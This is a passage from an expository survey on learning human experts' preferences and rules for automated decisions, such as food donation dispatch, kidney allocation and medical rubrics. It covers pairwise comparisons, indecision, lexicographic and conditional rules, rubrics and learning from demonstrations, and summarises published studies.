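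|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | In conflict |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Prefers the shelter |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two cases as nearly the same.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses a *small-improvement test* to show that two options are not equally good. Suppose the dispatcher can't choose between the shelter and the pantry, and then a road reopens that slightly shortens the drive to the shelter. If the two had been equally good, the shelter would now be better, so if the dispatcher still can't choose, they were not equal.

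The test needs some care because people overlook small differences, like the coffee drinker who can't taste one more grain of sugar. Say the dispatcher notices only gaps of more than 5 points and the pantry is 4 points ahead. A 6-point improvement to the shelter is noticeable by itself, but it puts the shelter only 2 points ahead, so the dispatcher still can't choose. An improvement of more than 10 points would always settle the choice for someone who merely overlooks small gaps, so a dispatcher who still can't choose after that is probably torn.

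### How stable are people's answers?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people, who each answered at least 300 questions over two weeks. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three cases on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial cases.

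Misclicks don't explain the difference between the easy and hard cases, because people had to confirm every choice and went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, since the patients in one of the easy cases differed in as many features as those in the hard ones. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores.

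The Bradley–Terry model also predicts inconsistent answers when scores are close, so these results don't prove that people were torn. Interviews provide more direct evidence. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the public explained their choices aloud. In one case, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life and a patient without dependents would gain 20. One participant, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose the second patient because of the extra years. Another chose the first and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". During the interviews, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered.

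Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision and found at least one in 18 of the 20 interviews. But they counted phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", so the result must include a good deal of ordinary hesitation.

Answers can also change because the person's criteria change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. The researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model with a neural network on each person's choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent criteria both shifted than for people who were stable in both.

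Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. A learner should trust their earlier answers if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a learner can't tell the reason from choices alone.

All three studies used members of the public and invented patients. Doctors may be more consistent, but expertise doesn't guarantee it. The Novartis chemists agreed with their own earlier answers roughly as often as a person would when answering one of Boerstler's controversial cases twice, which is about 80% of the time.

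### Forced answers and reported indecision

To measure the harm done by forced answers, Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with different weights for five features. Each decision was a choice among five candidates, and the learner asked about pairs of them. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model, which was correct whenever the person could decide. When the person was indifferent or in conflict, Flanigan and Si tried three other ways of answering. The table shows how much worse the learned policy was than the best policy, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates.

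| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing an answer therefore did little harm to typical decisions, though the loss was large for some. The learned weights also had errors of 14% to 24% of the maximum. When people fell back on their most important priority, as the participant who chose the extra years did, the learner overweighted that priority by 0.13 on average. Such errors matter if the charity wants to publish the weights as a statement of its values.

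Next, Flanigan and Si let the simulated people report that they were undecided. They also raised both thresholds to 0.4, which made indecision more common. After 25 questions, a learner that used these reports had an average loss of 0.03%, compared with 1.8% for one that discarded the undecided cases. Even a learner whose simulated people always chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts had a loss of 1.2%. A report of indecision puts a tight limit on the possible weights, as an answer of "about equal" does. The forced method did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about most cases.

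The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some noise. Real experts might say they are undecided just to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The learner also chose its own questions, and indecision may be less informative when the questions are random.

### Incomparability as an answer

Many systems discard a comparison if the expert can't make it. Drago and colleagues instead treat "cannot compare" as evidence that the expert has several objectives. Suppose there are two objectives, speed and safety, and let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each. Every possible answer gets a score:

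- first is better: (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- second is better: −(d₁ + d₂) / 2
- equally good: α
- cannot compare: γ × |d₁ − d₂| / √2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The numbers α and β describe how readily the expert answers "equally good" and "cannot compare", and γ describes how sensitive the expert is to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the expert calls an option better 94% of the time if it leads by 4 on both objectives. If it leads by 4 on speed and trails by 4 on safety, the expert says "cannot compare" 98% of the time. If the options are identical, the most likely answer is "equally good", at 48%. A model that only added the two leads would treat the last two cases the same, because the sum is zero in both.

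Letting the expert answer "cannot compare" makes the learner's task harder. That answer could mean that the first option is faster and the second safer, but it fits the reverse equally well. An explanation halfway between these two would make the options equally fast and equally safe, which fits the answer badly. The learner therefore can't always improve its estimate in small steps, and it may settle on a poor explanation. Drago and colleagues prove that every model of this kind with two or more objectives has this problem if it behaves sensibly in extreme cases. Their method also requires knowing the number of objectives in advance.

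### Somebody has to get the bread

One can object that "cannot say" doesn't help a charity whose dispatcher has a van full of bread and must send it somewhere. If a torn dispatcher usually sends it to the shelter, perhaps the system should learn that preference. The simulations don't refute this, because they measure every loss against a weighted sum of the priorities, and one candidate scores best on that sum even when the simulated person is torn. Flanigan and Si use the sum for convenience and don't claim that people would prefer the policy it selects.

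But a necessary decision isn't always evidence of a preference. Suppose the dispatcher is torn and picks the shelter because its number is at the top of the list. That is a reasonable way to get the bread delivered once, but a learner that records the choice as a preference may repeat it for hundreds of donations, passing over the pantry every time. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing a choice on people who cannot decide violates their rationality.

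If the dispatcher can answer "cannot say", the charity can choose openly how to handle such cases. It might alternate between the two recipients or ask the dispatcher to look at each case again. This is also a reason to record conflict and indifference separately, even though the distinction barely affected the speed of learning in the simulations. A coin flip is fine when the dispatcher doesn't care, but a person may want to review the cases that are painful to decide. However, bread can spoil while it waits for a review, and the system can automate less if the dispatcher is often torn.

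### Asking about policies and priorities

To learn a rule about the whole month, the learner can ask the dispatcher to compare monthly plans, or summaries that list each district's deliveries and the average drive. Letting the dispatcher report indecision does not recover such a rule. In the example with two donations, a dispatcher who prefers sending one to each district over sending both north reveals that the weight of fairness is above 1/3, which even thousands of questions about single donations could not establish. Keswani and colleagues mention earlier studies that asked people to compare whole policies for allocating scarce resources.

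The choice of plans to compare still matters. If the learner only compares "both north" with "both south", it learns that the dispatcher prefers the north, but not that one each is better than either. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021). In their illustration, 60% of people prefer a comfortable driving policy to a fast one, but a majority prefers a random mix of the two to either. Overall comparisons of the two original policies can't reveal this, so Bhatia and colleagues ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately, then look for a mix that does acceptably well on all of them. In their user study, people preferred the resulting mix overall to the one chosen from overall comparisons alone. These are a group's preferences, however, and a single dispatcher may not want a compromise.

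Flanigan and Si suggest asking the expert for the priorities directly. The expert first describes in words how the policy should and shouldn't behave, and someone turns each priority into a utility for whole policies. The learner then has to estimate only the weights, which it does from the expert's answers to comparisons. The expert can also be asked to explain an answer, and if the explanation reveals a new priority, the learner adds it to the list and reinterprets the earlier answers. If the dispatcher has mentioned a 55% share for the north, the learner can take into account that an answer of "north" may be about balance. If the shares are equal and the gaps cancel, finding the weight still requires questions about whole plans.

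Flanigan and Si have not yet tested this with people, and turning words into utilities can introduce errors. A "fair share" could mean equal numbers of deliveries or equal amounts of food per resident, and the dispatcher may never have had to choose between them. The list may also be incomplete. Showing the dispatcher a few complete months would help catch both mistakes, because a plan can satisfy the formula and still look unfair.

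## Can the expert's rules be recovered from choices?

An expert who can't list all their priorities may still follow a rule, and a learner could try to work out that rule from the expert's choices. The dispatcher could then check it. A rule such as "Serve anyone who has waited a month, then pick the shortest drive" is much easier to check, correct or publish than eight weights.

The expert's rule is hard to recover because several rules can explain the same choices. Suppose the dispatcher has always picked the recipient who had waited longer, and the drive was never more than 15 minutes longer. A strict priority for waiting explains these choices, but so does a v of 20. The learner can only tell the two apart by asking an unusual question, such as whether one more week of waiting outweighs 45 more minutes of driving, which it does under strict priority but not with a v of 20.

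### Finding the order of priorities

If the dispatcher applies yes-or-no criteria in strict order, the learner can find the order by elimination. Suppose it has three answers:

| | Recipient the dispatcher chose | Recipient the dispatcher rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | A month without food, no fridge, far away | Fed recently, has a fridge, nearby |
| Answer 2 | Fed recently, has a fridge, far away | Fed recently, no fridge, nearby |
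| Answer 3 | A month without food, no fridge, nearby | A month without food, no fridge, far away |

The first criterion can't favour a recipient that the dispatcher rejected. In answer 1, the fridge and the distance both favour the rejected recipient, so the month without food comes first. It explains answer 1, so the learner sets that answer aside. Of the two remaining criteria, distance favours the rejected recipient in answer 2, so the fridge comes second and distance third.

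This method always finds an order that fits if there is one. But if the dispatcher makes mistakes, there may be no such order, and the learner has to look for the one that fits the most answers. Ten criteria have 3,628,800 possible orders. Whether a pair is still undecided depends only on which criteria the rule has already applied, not on their order, so a program can work through the 1,024 possible sets of criteria instead. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, use this shortcut, a form of dynamic programming, to find the best order. They also test a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising orders. The orders it found were nearly as good as the best ones, and predicted new preferences better than those from a simple method that picks one criterion at a time.

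Strict priority is often too strict, because few dispatchers would send a volunteer an extra hour to reach someone who has waited one day longer. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, let the expert ignore small differences. Their method learns several reward functions in order of priority, each with a threshold ε. With two rewards,

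P(A over B) = P(A clearly better on reward 1) + P(no clear difference on reward 1) × P(A clearly better on reward 2)

where "clearly better" means that the lead exceeds ε, apart from some random error. The method doesn't need a list of criteria to put in order, because it learns the reward functions themselves.

They applied it to records of liver transplants in the United States, which contain about 2.45 million comparisons between a patient who received a liver and another who could have received it. They described each patient by need, based on how many days the patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the number of days the transplant would add. An ordinary model with a single reward made one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so about 104 extra days of benefit would offset a 65-day difference in need. The model with two rewards gave priority to need, and almost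 no amount of benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

This fits the actual procedure, in which the sickest patient gets the first offer and the patient's doctors may decline it to wait for a more suitable liver. The rule therefore describes a system with several decision-makers, and perhaps none of them would put it this way.

In a simulated cancer treatment, the expert first wanted an average white blood cell count of at least 5 and then the smallest possible tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the two-reward model correctly predicted 92.4% of new choices, compared with 89.1% for a single-reward model. The expert's choices came from a program that followed the same kind of two-step rule as the two-reward model, which gave that model an advantage.

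A rule with thresholds can sound sensible and still produce circular preferences. Suppose the dispatcher gives priority to waiting time but chooses the shorter drive when waiting times differ by less than four weeks. The pantry (10 minutes, 1 week) then beats the shelter (25 minutes, 4 weeks), and the shelter beats the after-school programme (42 minutes, 6 weeks). But the programme beats the pantry, because it has waited five weeks longer. Somebody therefore has to decide what to do when all three want the bread. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar example to show that no single reward function can reproduce their model.

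### Finding out what a preference depends on

To learn a CP-net, the learner has to find out which features affect the preferred value of each feature. For example, the best delivery time depends on the recipient. The learner can find these dependencies by comparing options that differ in only one feature.

Suppose the dispatcher prefers a morning delivery to an afternoon one when bread goes to the pantry on a weekday. The learner then changes everything else and asks about vegetables for the shelter at the weekend. If the dispatcher now prefers the afternoon, the food, the recipient or the day must matter. The learner next asks about bread for the shelter on a weekday. If the dispatcher still prefers the afternoon, changing the recipient was enough to reverse the preference.

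With more features, the learner can change half of them at a time to narrow down the cause, as it did with v. If there are ten yes-or-no features and each depends on at most one other, the learner needs at most six questions per feature, or 60 in total. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives an algorithm for this case that needs close to the smallest possible number of questions. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm can also handle some wrong or missing answers.

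With more complicated dependencies, where the second feature can depend on the first, the third on the first two, and so on, the tables for ten features have up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. The results of Alanazi and colleagues imply that no method can always learn all of these entries with fewer than 1,023 comparisons. In practice, an expert's conditional rules can therefore be recovered only if most features depend on few others.

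The learner also has to be able to choose its questions. Earlier research found that learning CP-nets from arbitrary comparisons can take an impractical amount of computation, even if each feature depends on at most two others. Comparing options that differ in only one feature avoids this problem, but two recipients in a charity's records usually differ in many.

### Asking whether a plan is acceptable

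Some rules divide options into acceptable and unacceptable ones instead of ranking them. Computer scientists call an exact rule of this kind a *formal specification*. The usual way to learn one is to ask *membership queries*, such as "is this plan acceptable?" Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, combine these with comparison questions, which they expect people to answer more accurately.

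Suppose the learner knows that the dispatcher has one of three rules:

| Possible rule | Plan 1: phone first, arrive at 2 pm | Plan 2: don't phone, arrive at 10 am |
|---|---|---|
| Phone first | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Arrive before noon | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Do both | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The learner first asks which plan is better, and the dispatcher picks plan 1. This rules out "arrive before noon", because under that rule the dispatcher would have preferred an unacceptable plan to an acceptable one. The learner next asks whether plan 1 is acceptable. If it is, the rule is "phone first", and if it isn't, the rule is "do both". With membership queries alone, the learner might have needed to ask about both plans.

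The method assumes that the expert never prefers an unacceptable plan to an acceptable one. Even then, comparisons alone can't identify the rule, because any set of answers fits both a rule that accepts every plan and a rule that accepts none. But they can greatly reduce the number of membership queries. If the learner knew the dispatcher's complete ranking of 1,000 plans, it would need only about ten membership queries to find where the acceptable plans end.

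The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a few rules that fit all the answers so far, starting with the simplest.
2. Generate plans that these rules classify differently.
3. Estimate how many rules each possible question would eliminate, taking into account what the question costs.
4. Ask the chosen question and discard the rules that don't fit the answer.

In step 3, the algorithm follows one of two strategies. One considers the worst possible answer, and the other considers how useful each type of question has been so far. The algorithm gradually relies more on whichever strategy works better. If the expert often can't compare two plans, for example, it learns to ask for fewer comparisons. When answers contradict each other, it can drop them or ask the expert to correct them. Once a single rule remains, someone still has to confirm it or give a counterexample, since the true rule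 may be more complicated than any the algorithm has tried.

Shah and colleagues tested this on seven standard problems in which the rule concerns strings of zeros and ones. In the fourth, a string is acceptable if it never has more than two zeros in a row, like a rule that nobody should go more than two weeks in a row without a delivery. The table shows their results when a membership query costs 8 and a comparison costs 1. The last two columns give the total cost of the questions.

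| Problem | Membership queries alone | Membership queries in the mix | Comparisons in the mix | Cost without comparisons | Cost of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 29 | 28 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56 | 36 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58 | 38 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 54 | 47 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

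The mix always required fewer membership queries, but in the two hardest problems it needed so many comparisons that the total effort increased. In a separate test, a robot had to learn that it must dry off between visiting water and recharging. Each time the relative effort assigned to membership queries doubled, the learner used about two more comparisons for every membership query it saved. A program answered all the questions, so these effort values are assumptions. If an expert can quickly tell whether a plan is acceptable, comparisons may not save any effort.

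### Simplifying first, then comparing

People often simplify information before using it. In the interviews about kidney patients, some participants cared only about whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. A formula with a fixed weight per dependent can't express this, because it makes going from two dependents to three as important as going from none to one.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore model a choice in two stages. The person first converts each feature into a simpler value, and then adds up the differences between the two options:

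P(A over B) = σ([h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + … + [hₙ(aₙ) − hₙ(bₙ)])

Here σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The learner estimates each curve h from the choices. A flat curve means the person ignores the feature, and a sudden step means only a threshold matters. A curve may also depend on one other feature.

In one participant's curves, the first dependent mattered much more than the second, past crimes mattered little, and extra years of life counted only for patients without dependents. Someone can read this as a rule and ask the participant whether it's right. A model with fixed weights also showed that dependents mattered and crimes didn't, but it missed the difference between the first and second dependent and the link between dependents and years of life.

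The researchers also tested the method on simulated people with known rules. One of them gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents and a point to each who had waited more than six years, then added some random error. The learned curves showed the thresholds for dependents and waiting time.

The evidence from real people is weaker, because the two-stage models predicted their choices hardly any better than fixed weights did. In the first of two studies, both were right 90% of the time. In the second, the two-stage models were right 90% of the time and fixed weights 89%. For the participant with the interesting curves, the figures were 78% and 76%, with a spread of four to five points between repeated tests. The choices therefore don't show that people followed the more readable rules. Cousins and colleagues have not yet asked people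 whether they understand or trust the curves.

They also point out that a readable model can reveal habits the system shouldn't copy, such as shortcuts people take when tired, so that someone can replace that part of the rule. Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) have a similar aim in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*. They break down chemists' "like" and "dislike" answers into preferences about separate aspects of a molecule, so that a project could give each chemist more influence over the properties they know best.

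### Principles in plain language

All these methods start with a list of features. A language model can instead read the options themselves and suggest reasons for a choice in ordinary words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses one to compress a set of preferences into a short list of principles. In constitutional AI, an AI model judges answers according to written principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find the principles that best allow a model to reproduce judgements people have already made.

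For the dispatcher, the method would start with a language model proposing several principles that could explain each choice between two recipients, such as "choose the recipient that has waited longer" or "choose the one that serves hot meals". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether it favours the first recipient, favours the second or isn't relevant. The program ranks the principles by the number of pairs where they favour the dispatcher's choice minus the number where they favour the other recipient, and keeps the best few.

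In one test, the researchers used 648 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already judged. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The language model they used, GPT-4o, agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them, so it is hard to tell whether the principles explain the human judgements or whether the model just followed its existing preferences.

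To separate the two, Findeis and colleagues reversed every judgement, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed judgements without principles, but 66% with principles extracted from the reversed data. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles. When the researchers used all 648 pairs, half of them for testing, the figures for GPT-4o were 34% and 61%. The principles therefore contained information about the preferences, but left about a third of the judgements unexplained.

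The method also tends to lose rare rules. By default, it discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, because such principles may not apply more widely. Suppose the dispatcher never sends food containing nuts to a school, and the question comes up in 2% of donations. The method could discard this principle even if it were right every time, although it may be the most important one. Anyone who relies on the extracted principles should ask the expert separately about rare cases where a mistake would be serious.

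### Written rules against learned models

In *WeBuildAI*, the study at 412 Food Rescue by Lee and colleagues, 10 of the 15 participants who finished preferred the model learned from their comparisons, and 5 preferred the scoring rule they had written. While writing the rule, participants tested it on three to five pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

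Before picking a model, participants answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher showed them how often each model had predicted their answers, how it weighed the factors, and every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. One of the 15 didn't answer all the new comparisons, so accuracies are available for 14:

| Participant | Learned model | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
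| School dining manager (D2) | 86% | 68% |
| Grocery store manager (D4) | 78% | 68% |
| Food Rescue employee (F2) | 92% | 68% |
| Food Rescue employee (F3) | 92% | 86% |
| Human services manager (R1) | 90% | 80% |
| Shelter and pantry director (R2) | 90% | 76% |
| Food pantry employee (R3) | 78% | 70% |
| Food pantry employee (R5) | 94% | 92% |
| Meal delivery manager (R7) | 74% | 74% |
| Volunteer (V1) | 90% | 76% |
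| Volunteer (V3) | 92% | 82% |
| Volunteer couple (V4) | 78% | **82%** |
| Volunteer (V5) | 56% | **80%** |
| Volunteer (V6) | 68% | **88%** |

The learned models were right 83% of the time on average and the written rules 78%. The learned model did better for ten participants and the written rule for three. Of those three, the couple's written rule was ahead by only two pairs out of 50, but the other two volunteers' rules were far ahead. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate when people said they had applied their rules inconsistently.

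They warn that the group was too small to show which kind of model is generally more accurate. Many participants had also built their learned model last, and writing a rule sometimes changed how people answered later comparisons. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rule that size shouldn't matter, then used the new comparisons to check that decision. Part of the accuracy of a model trained on those answers came from the written rule.

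R2, the shelter and pantry director, chose the written rule even though it predicted 76% of R2's answers and the learned model predicted 90%. R2 trusted neither the answers nor the model built from them, and believed that a policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions. Accuracy on new comparisons can't settle whether the rule or the model is better, because a rule written to correct how someone usually chooses should fail to predict some of their choices.

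The other four who chose written rules did so because they felt their own rules weighed the important factors better and left out the unimportant ones. They also disagreed with some patterns in the learned models, which might, for example, give steadily more weight to larger organisations.

The two kinds of question brought out different priorities in one employee, F3. The comparisons reminded her of daily work, so she paid attention to travel time. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She found the written rule appealing as an ideal but chose the learned model, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Other participants said comparisons felt emotional because they thought of real organisations, while writing a rule felt "robotic".

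In the final system, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants wanted the staff to have more influence, so staff received 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. On records of 1,760 past donations, the half of recipients who received the least would have received about 20% of the food under the system, compared with 5% under the human dispatchers. The typical drive would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15.

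A human dispatcher would still make the final choice from the 12 highest-ranked recipients. One employee liked this because a dispatcher might know that a particular organisation loves peaches and bakes peach pies, a factor not included in any of the models.

### Criteria with points

Experts can also write their criteria for each case instead of one general rule. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical answers by chatbots, 262 doctors wrote lists of criteria for 5,000 conversations. Such a list is a *rubric*. Each criterion has between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and

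score = points earned / total of all positive points

Developers have since used rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning to train chatbots to give answers that earn more points. Unlike a comparison, a rubric states the reason for every point, and another doctor can dispute a single line. Rubric scores, like other scores, can also show that all the available answers are bad.

But the doctors have to write numbers again, and adding them up assumes that good points can make up for bad ones. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about medication and −8 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that does all three earns 7 of 15 possible points, or 47%. An answer that only asks about medication earns 33%. A doctor might reject both, or think the dangerous dose should disqualify the first answer whatever else it contains.

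Comparisons could help check the points in a rubric. If doctors consistently prefer an answer with a lower score, either a point value is wrong or the rubric is missing a criterion. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how often a reward function agrees with an expert's ranking, would also work for a rubric.

### Rules and weights together

GUIDE, the system for investors that keeps hard and soft rules separate from its weights, checks the rules and the weights against each other. If the current weights favour a portfolio that breaks one of the investor's rules, GUIDE can prompt the investor to say whether the rule is absolute or only a tendency, and exactly where the limit lies. Depending on the answer, "I avoid risky funds" may become a strict limit or a preference that other advantages can outweigh.

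Later choices can also change a rule. The system turns a soft rule into a hard one if the evidence for it becomes strong enough, and softens a hard rule if the investor repeatedly chooses portfolios that violate it. A single misunderstanding therefore doesn't have to exclude good options forever. But a few careless choices could also weaken a limit the investor meant seriously.

GUIDE combines the investor's own rules with rules from survey data about people with similar characteristics. For example, if investors over 55 tend to have shorter time horizons than average, the system can start with that assumption for a new investor in that age group. A developer sees each survey rule as an English sentence and can accept, edit or reject it before the system uses it. Survey rules describe what similar people prefer, so the investor's own answers must be able to override them.

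Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on a list of 75 portfolios with five types of investor, each simulated by a language model in 50 runs. After one question, the average regret was 0.28 with GUIDE and 0.65 to 0.68 with two earlier systems. After five questions, it was 0.04 with GUIDE, more than 90% lower than with either earlier system.

Most of the early advantage came from the survey data and from asking investors which aspects of a portfolio mattered to them. A version that used both but otherwise asked only for pairwise comparisons started with the same regret as the full system, which also asked about rules. The full system did at least as well for the first five questions, but its regret then fluctuated, and for two types of investor the comparison-only version ended with better recommendations. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type can disturb weights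 that already fit well.

The test provides little evidence about the value of hard rules, because it calculated regret from a weighted sum of each portfolio's features. By that measure, a large enough advantage can always make up for crossing a limit. A real investor who refuses to hold tobacco shares would reject a portfolio that includes them, whatever its other advantages.

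## When is it better to ask for a demonstration?

The food charity already has thousands of demonstrations from its dispatcher, one for each past delivery. A learner could use these records without asking the dispatcher any questions. It could copy what the dispatcher did or try to work out what the dispatcher was aiming for.

Copying an expert's decisions is called *behavioural cloning*. The learner trains a policy to predict the dispatcher's decision in each recorded situation, treating that decision as correct. This can work well when decisions are largely separate, as most donations are, but it works less well when each action leads to the next situation. If a system that copies a driver makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one, and after the first mistake it may be in a position that no demonstration covers. Copying also preserves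 bad habits. A perfect copy of the dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue would keep sending most donations to the same few convenient recipients.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations would be the best possible behaviour, or close to it. The system then maximises that reward, so it can handle situations the expert never met. But Drago and colleagues note that more than one reward function usually explains the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because it makes all options equally good. The learner therefore needs a further assumption about how people choose what to do. It can also mistake a habit for a goal. If the records show the dispatcher making convenient choices, it will infer that the dispatcher values convenience.

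### Choosing from two options or from all of them

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of evidence. A person chooses from a set of options, each corresponding to something the robot could do. The probability of each choice follows Luce's formula, with the trajectories' rewards as utilities.

The sum in that formula has two terms for a comparison, one for each trajectory shown, while for a demonstration it has a term for every trajectory the person could have carried out. The formula also covers less obvious choices, such as switching a robot off, where the person chooses a trajectory that stops at that point over the one the robot was about to complete.

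A demonstration contains so much information because the expert chooses from a longer list of options. Suppose the pantry, the shelter and the after-school programme from the first section all want the bread, and the dispatcher sends it to the shelter. If the dispatcher never makes mistakes, v must be above 5, or the pantry would have scored higher, and below 8.5, or the programme would have. A comparison between the shelter and the pantry would have shown only that v is above 5. With 50 possible recipients, one delivery shows how the chosen recipient compares with each of the other 49.

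However, the learner has to guess which options the dispatcher considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward function. Suppose v is 9, so the dispatcher would rather serve the programme, but the programme is closed for the holidays and the closure isn't in the records. The bread goes to the shelter, and the learner wrongly rules out every value above 8.5. In a comparison, the learner supplies both options, so it doesn't have to guess them.

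The learner also has to guess how skilled the person is, which β represents. A volunteer might avoid a narrow street because it is hard to drive a van there. A learner that assumes the volunteer is an excellent driver would conclude that narrow streets are bad in themselves, even if the finished system could drive down them easily. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) points out that a learner needs fewer examples if the demonstrator is optimal, which makes it tempting to assume skill.

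Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) were more cautious in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, where they generally set β to 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. In their model, if one trajectory is worth 3 points more than another, the odds are 20 to 1 that a person will choose it in a comparison, but a person is only 1.06 times as likely to demonstrate it as to demonstrate the other.

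### How much each example narrows the possibilities

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied four kinds of feedback, namely demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to a robot's trajectory and emergency stops. In a small grid world, five demonstrations left a smaller range of possible reward functions than five examples of any other kind, because each demonstration rules out many alternatives at once. With unlimited examples, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. The researchers also proved that unlimited, error-free comparisons narrow the range more than any of the other three.

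The dispatcher's choice shows why demonstrations become less informative than comparisons. Sending bread to the shelter shows that the shelter is the best of the three recipients, but not how the other two rank. However often the dispatcher repeats this choice, v could be anywhere between 5 and 8.5. If the learner asks for a comparison between the pantry and the programme, and the dispatcher picks the programme, v must be above 6.4. This doesn't change where today's bread should go, but it matters when the shelter is closed. Similarly, Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to identify a reward that works in another.

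Random comparisons are a slow way to find good behaviour when the number of questions is limited. Suppose a van has to make eight stops, which it can visit in 40,320 orders. A random pair of routes has only a 2% chance of including one of the best 1%, so the learner would need to show the dispatcher about 35 pairs to have an even chance of including a route that good. If the dispatcher knows the town, the learner could ask for a demonstration instead, and the dispatcher could draw such a route straight away.

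Larian and colleagues had this problem in a simulated world with patches of lava. Random pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much they touched the lava, so comparing them often revealed nothing about the main danger. Emergency stops worked better because they tended to come just before the robot entered the lava.

Choosing the examples well removes much of the difference. When a program that knew the true reward selected the most useful worlds and the most useful examples in each, the rewards learned from each of the four kinds of feedback worked almost perfectly in new worlds. A real learner doesn't know the true reward, but it can choose its questions by how much information it expects the answers to give. It has no such control over demonstrations people have already recorded.

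### Going beyond the demonstrator

An expert may recognise a good result without being able to produce it, as with the scrambled egg. Bıyık's thesis notes that people rarely give a robot near-optimal demonstrations. Even people who perform a task well may not want a machine to do it their way. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they did themselves, so a car that learned from their demonstrations would drive too aggressively for them.

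A learner that tries to justify the demonstrations is also unlikely to surpass them. Suppose three volunteers drive the same delivery round in 90, 75 and 60 minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning might take the fastest drive and look for a reward function that makes it nearly optimal. If someone ranks the three drives, the learner can instead infer that shorter drives are better and look for a route that takes 50 minutes.

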